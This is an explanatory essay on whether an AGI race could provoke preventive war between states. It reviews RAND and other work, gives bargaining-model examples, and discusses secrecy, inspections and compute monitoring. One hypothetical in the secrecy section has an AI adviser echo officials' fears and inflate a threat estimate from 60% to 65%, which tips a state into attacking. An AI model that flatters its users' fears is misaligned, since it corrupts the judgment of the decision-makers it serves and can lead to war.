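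The argument from power also requires the threatened state to expect ruin. The first premise listed in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the case for deterrence by sabotage, is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller suggests that China's leaders might instead let American firms reach AGI first and then copy it, expecting to put it to better use. They would then want to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

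Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios for preventive war and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. One possible reason for the second is that a state with a monopoly might already have the military advantage and expect to lose little in a war, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a strong rival over gains the rival might never make.

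### Sudden and gradual gains

Pruet and colleagues argue that the risk of an attack depends on how abruptly AI improves. In their example, one state leads in AI, and the other must either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. The lagging state loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but attacking looks better if AI suddenly brings a decisive advantage. A lagging state is therefore less likely to attack if it believes it still has time to respond than if it thinks its rival is about to pull away.

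Powell's condition for preventive war supports the same conclusion. Suppose two states share $100 a year, war would destroy a fifth of it, and both value next year's income at 90% of this year's. The leading state's chance of winning a war is 0.4 today and will eventually be 0.8. The lagging state can get the equivalent of $48 a year by fighting now. If the leader's chance rises to 0.8 within a year, the best offer it can credibly make is worth only about $42 a year, so the lagging state fights. If the rise takes four years, at 0.1 a year, the leader can give up the full $100 each year until then, which makes its best credible offer worth about $58 a year, and the states can settle.

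Progress that is gradual overall could still be sudden in one area that matters for war. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold. The field would then have made a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the first deployment of the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines. They acknowledge that no one can yet say how much AI will speed up science, and that experts disagree widely.

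### Fearon's doubts about a shift in power

Fearon doubts that AGI could shift power between nuclear-armed states enough to matter. In his chapter in the RAND collection, he argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. To change that, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that eliminated all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence.

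A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that no one could rehearse under real conditions, and the rival could make it harder with decoys and hidden weapons. If missile defences became nearly perfect, states could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory, as criminals smuggle drugs. Even a brilliant AI-designed weapon would need factories, training and many organisational decisions before it changed the military balance, giving rivals time to respond.

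In Powell's terms, nuclear weapons limit how much AI can improve a state's chance of winning, and they make war far more destructive. If states are patient, a rise of 0.4 in the rival's chance of winning causes a preventive war only if war would destroy less than about 29% of the value at stake, and a nuclear exchange would destroy far more.

The argument applies less to states without nuclear weapons, and to territory that a nuclear state would not risk its cities to defend. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize such territory, and discusses how better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AGI would favour defenders once several states had it, because attackers must expose themselves to cross ground. He also thinks the threat of cyberattacks could make commanders on both sides less sure that their own systems would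 work, which might discourage them from starting a war.

Leaders may not share his view of what AI can do. Mueller stresses that peace depends more on what they believe about AI than on its real capabilities. A government might attack because it wrongly thinks a rival will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear weapons, and the cause would then be misperception. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives a precedent. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had gained a large lead, first in bombers and then in missiles.

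AI may encourage such fears because policymakers seem to think that falling behind means losing everything. AI Frontiers contrasts this with older weapons. Germany launched about 59% as many capital ships as Britain between 1908 and 1912 but could still threaten the British fleet. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads to the American 3,700.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage for whoever reaches AGI first drives an all-out race. They want to deter attacks by making the AI industry more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If a data centre's owner could quickly restore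 what an attack destroyed, the attacker would gain little time, and the attack might no longer be worth making. This would work even if neither side trusted the other or knew how far the other's AI had advanced.

### How hard it is to measure AI

Sarah Kreps gives hidden information the larger role. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives when states do not know what their rivals' systems can do. Faster progress could make war less likely if governments could follow it, and she assumes they will see test results, the scale of training and similar signs, even if the details of each system stay secret.

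Even public test results can be hard to interpret. AI Frontiers reports strong disagreement over whether anyone can benchmark AI models accurately, and adds that even an accurate benchmark would not show how a system would perform in battle.

Lonergan points out that even a model's developers struggle to work out how it reached a particular answer. Outsiders know less, because companies keep their models and training data private, and even models described as open do not reveal everything about their data and code.

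This gives some support to the premise that AI makes power harder for rivals to observe. But the difficulty counts as private information only where outsiders know less than the developer. A developer may know better than outsiders how to get the most from its model, and a rival that relied on public tests could then underrate the model.

Computing power is easier to observe. In another chapter of the collection, Miles Brundage writes that companies and governments can already make informed estimates of how much of it others have. But a country can use a data centre in another country, the same chips can serve many purposes, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. An estimate of a rival's chips may therefore narrow down what the rival could have built without showing what it has built.

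### When secrecy prevents a war

Early disclosure can make war more likely when there is a commitment problem, even if opacity is also a cause of war. The following example, which does not come from any of these works, shows how.

Two patient states share $100 a year, and war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. State A would win a war today with probability 0.6. Its rival B may have a secret AI project that would raise B's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8. The states cannot make a deal beforehand to prevent this rise, and A will see it once it happens.

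As in the earlier example of a secret weapons programme, fighting now is worth $48 a year to A, and waiting is worth at most $68 if B has no project. If B has one, it will be able to secure 0.8 × $80 = $64, which leaves A at most $36. Let *q* be the probability, given A's evidence, that the project exists. Waiting is then worth at most 68 − 32*q* dollars to A, so A attacks if *q* is above 0.625.

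If A learns the truth early, it attacks whenever the project exists and never when it does not.

| Chance that the project exists | Risk of war under secrecy | Risk of war with early disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 30% |
| 50% | None | 50% |
| 70% | Certain | 70% |
| 90% | Certain | 90% |

When suspicion is weak, secrecy keeps the peace because A lets a real project go ahead. A later regrets this, but by then B is too strong to attack. When suspicion is strong, secrecy leads A to attack some rivals that have no project. Near the threshold, a small error can decide whether A attacks. If the evidence supports a 60% chance that B has a project, but an AI adviser that echoes officials' fears persuades them it is 65%, A attacks.

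Secrecy is more dangerous when fighting is less destructive. If fighting destroyed only 5% of the value instead of 20%, A would attack at any suspicion above about 13%. A government may expect losses this small from sabotage if it thinks it can hide its role in a cyberattack. But the rival might trace the attack and retaliate, which could make the losses much larger than expected.

The example assumes that B cannot stop the project. If B could abandon it and prove that it had, early disclosure might prevent the war. It does so in Debs and Monteiro's model, where the threat of attack deters a state from arming openly. With AI, stopping might mean giving up research that is also valuable to the civilian economy, so a government could resist even a credible threat.

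### What inspections can prove

Inspections help a state that has nothing to hide. In the example with a 70% chance of a project, A attacks B if B stays closed. B therefore has strong reason to admit inspectors if it has no project and to refuse them if it does, so A concludes from a refusal that B has a project. Inspections prevent an attack in the 30% of cases where B is innocent, but A still attacks in the other 70%.

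When the chance is 50%, inspections can make things worse. A would not have attacked anyone, but if innocent rivals let inspectors in anyway, A can infer that those that refuse have a dangerous project, and it attacks them. A government with a dangerous project can gain from inspections only as part of a deal that also makes it safe to give the project up.

An innocent state can also struggle to prove its innocence, as Iraq did after destroying its weapons without keeping adequate records. Brundage proposes accounting for how a country uses its large stocks of advanced chips, so that little computing power is unexplained. Special hardware could also confirm that an AI system had certain properties without exposing the rest of it. He thinks monitoring could work for the most advanced systems but not for the many smaller ones. If an important advance is possible in a small data centre, as Pruet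 and colleagues suggest, an honest state might account for nearly all its chips and still be suspected.

Even an honest state might refuse inspections. In their contribution to the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely connected that inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. Inspectors might also learn where to aim an attack. If innocent governments have such good reasons to keep inspectors out, a refusal is weaker evidence of guilt. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones.

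Governments have so far concentrated on easier steps. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that sixty countries have endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It also suggests an agreement to share information about autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. It cites the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons as a sign that both countries want to avoid an accidental war.

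An agreement on incidents could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Reassuring a state that fears a decisive shift in power would take much more, because even a complete inspection of what a rival has now cannot show what the rival will demand once its AI has made it stronger.
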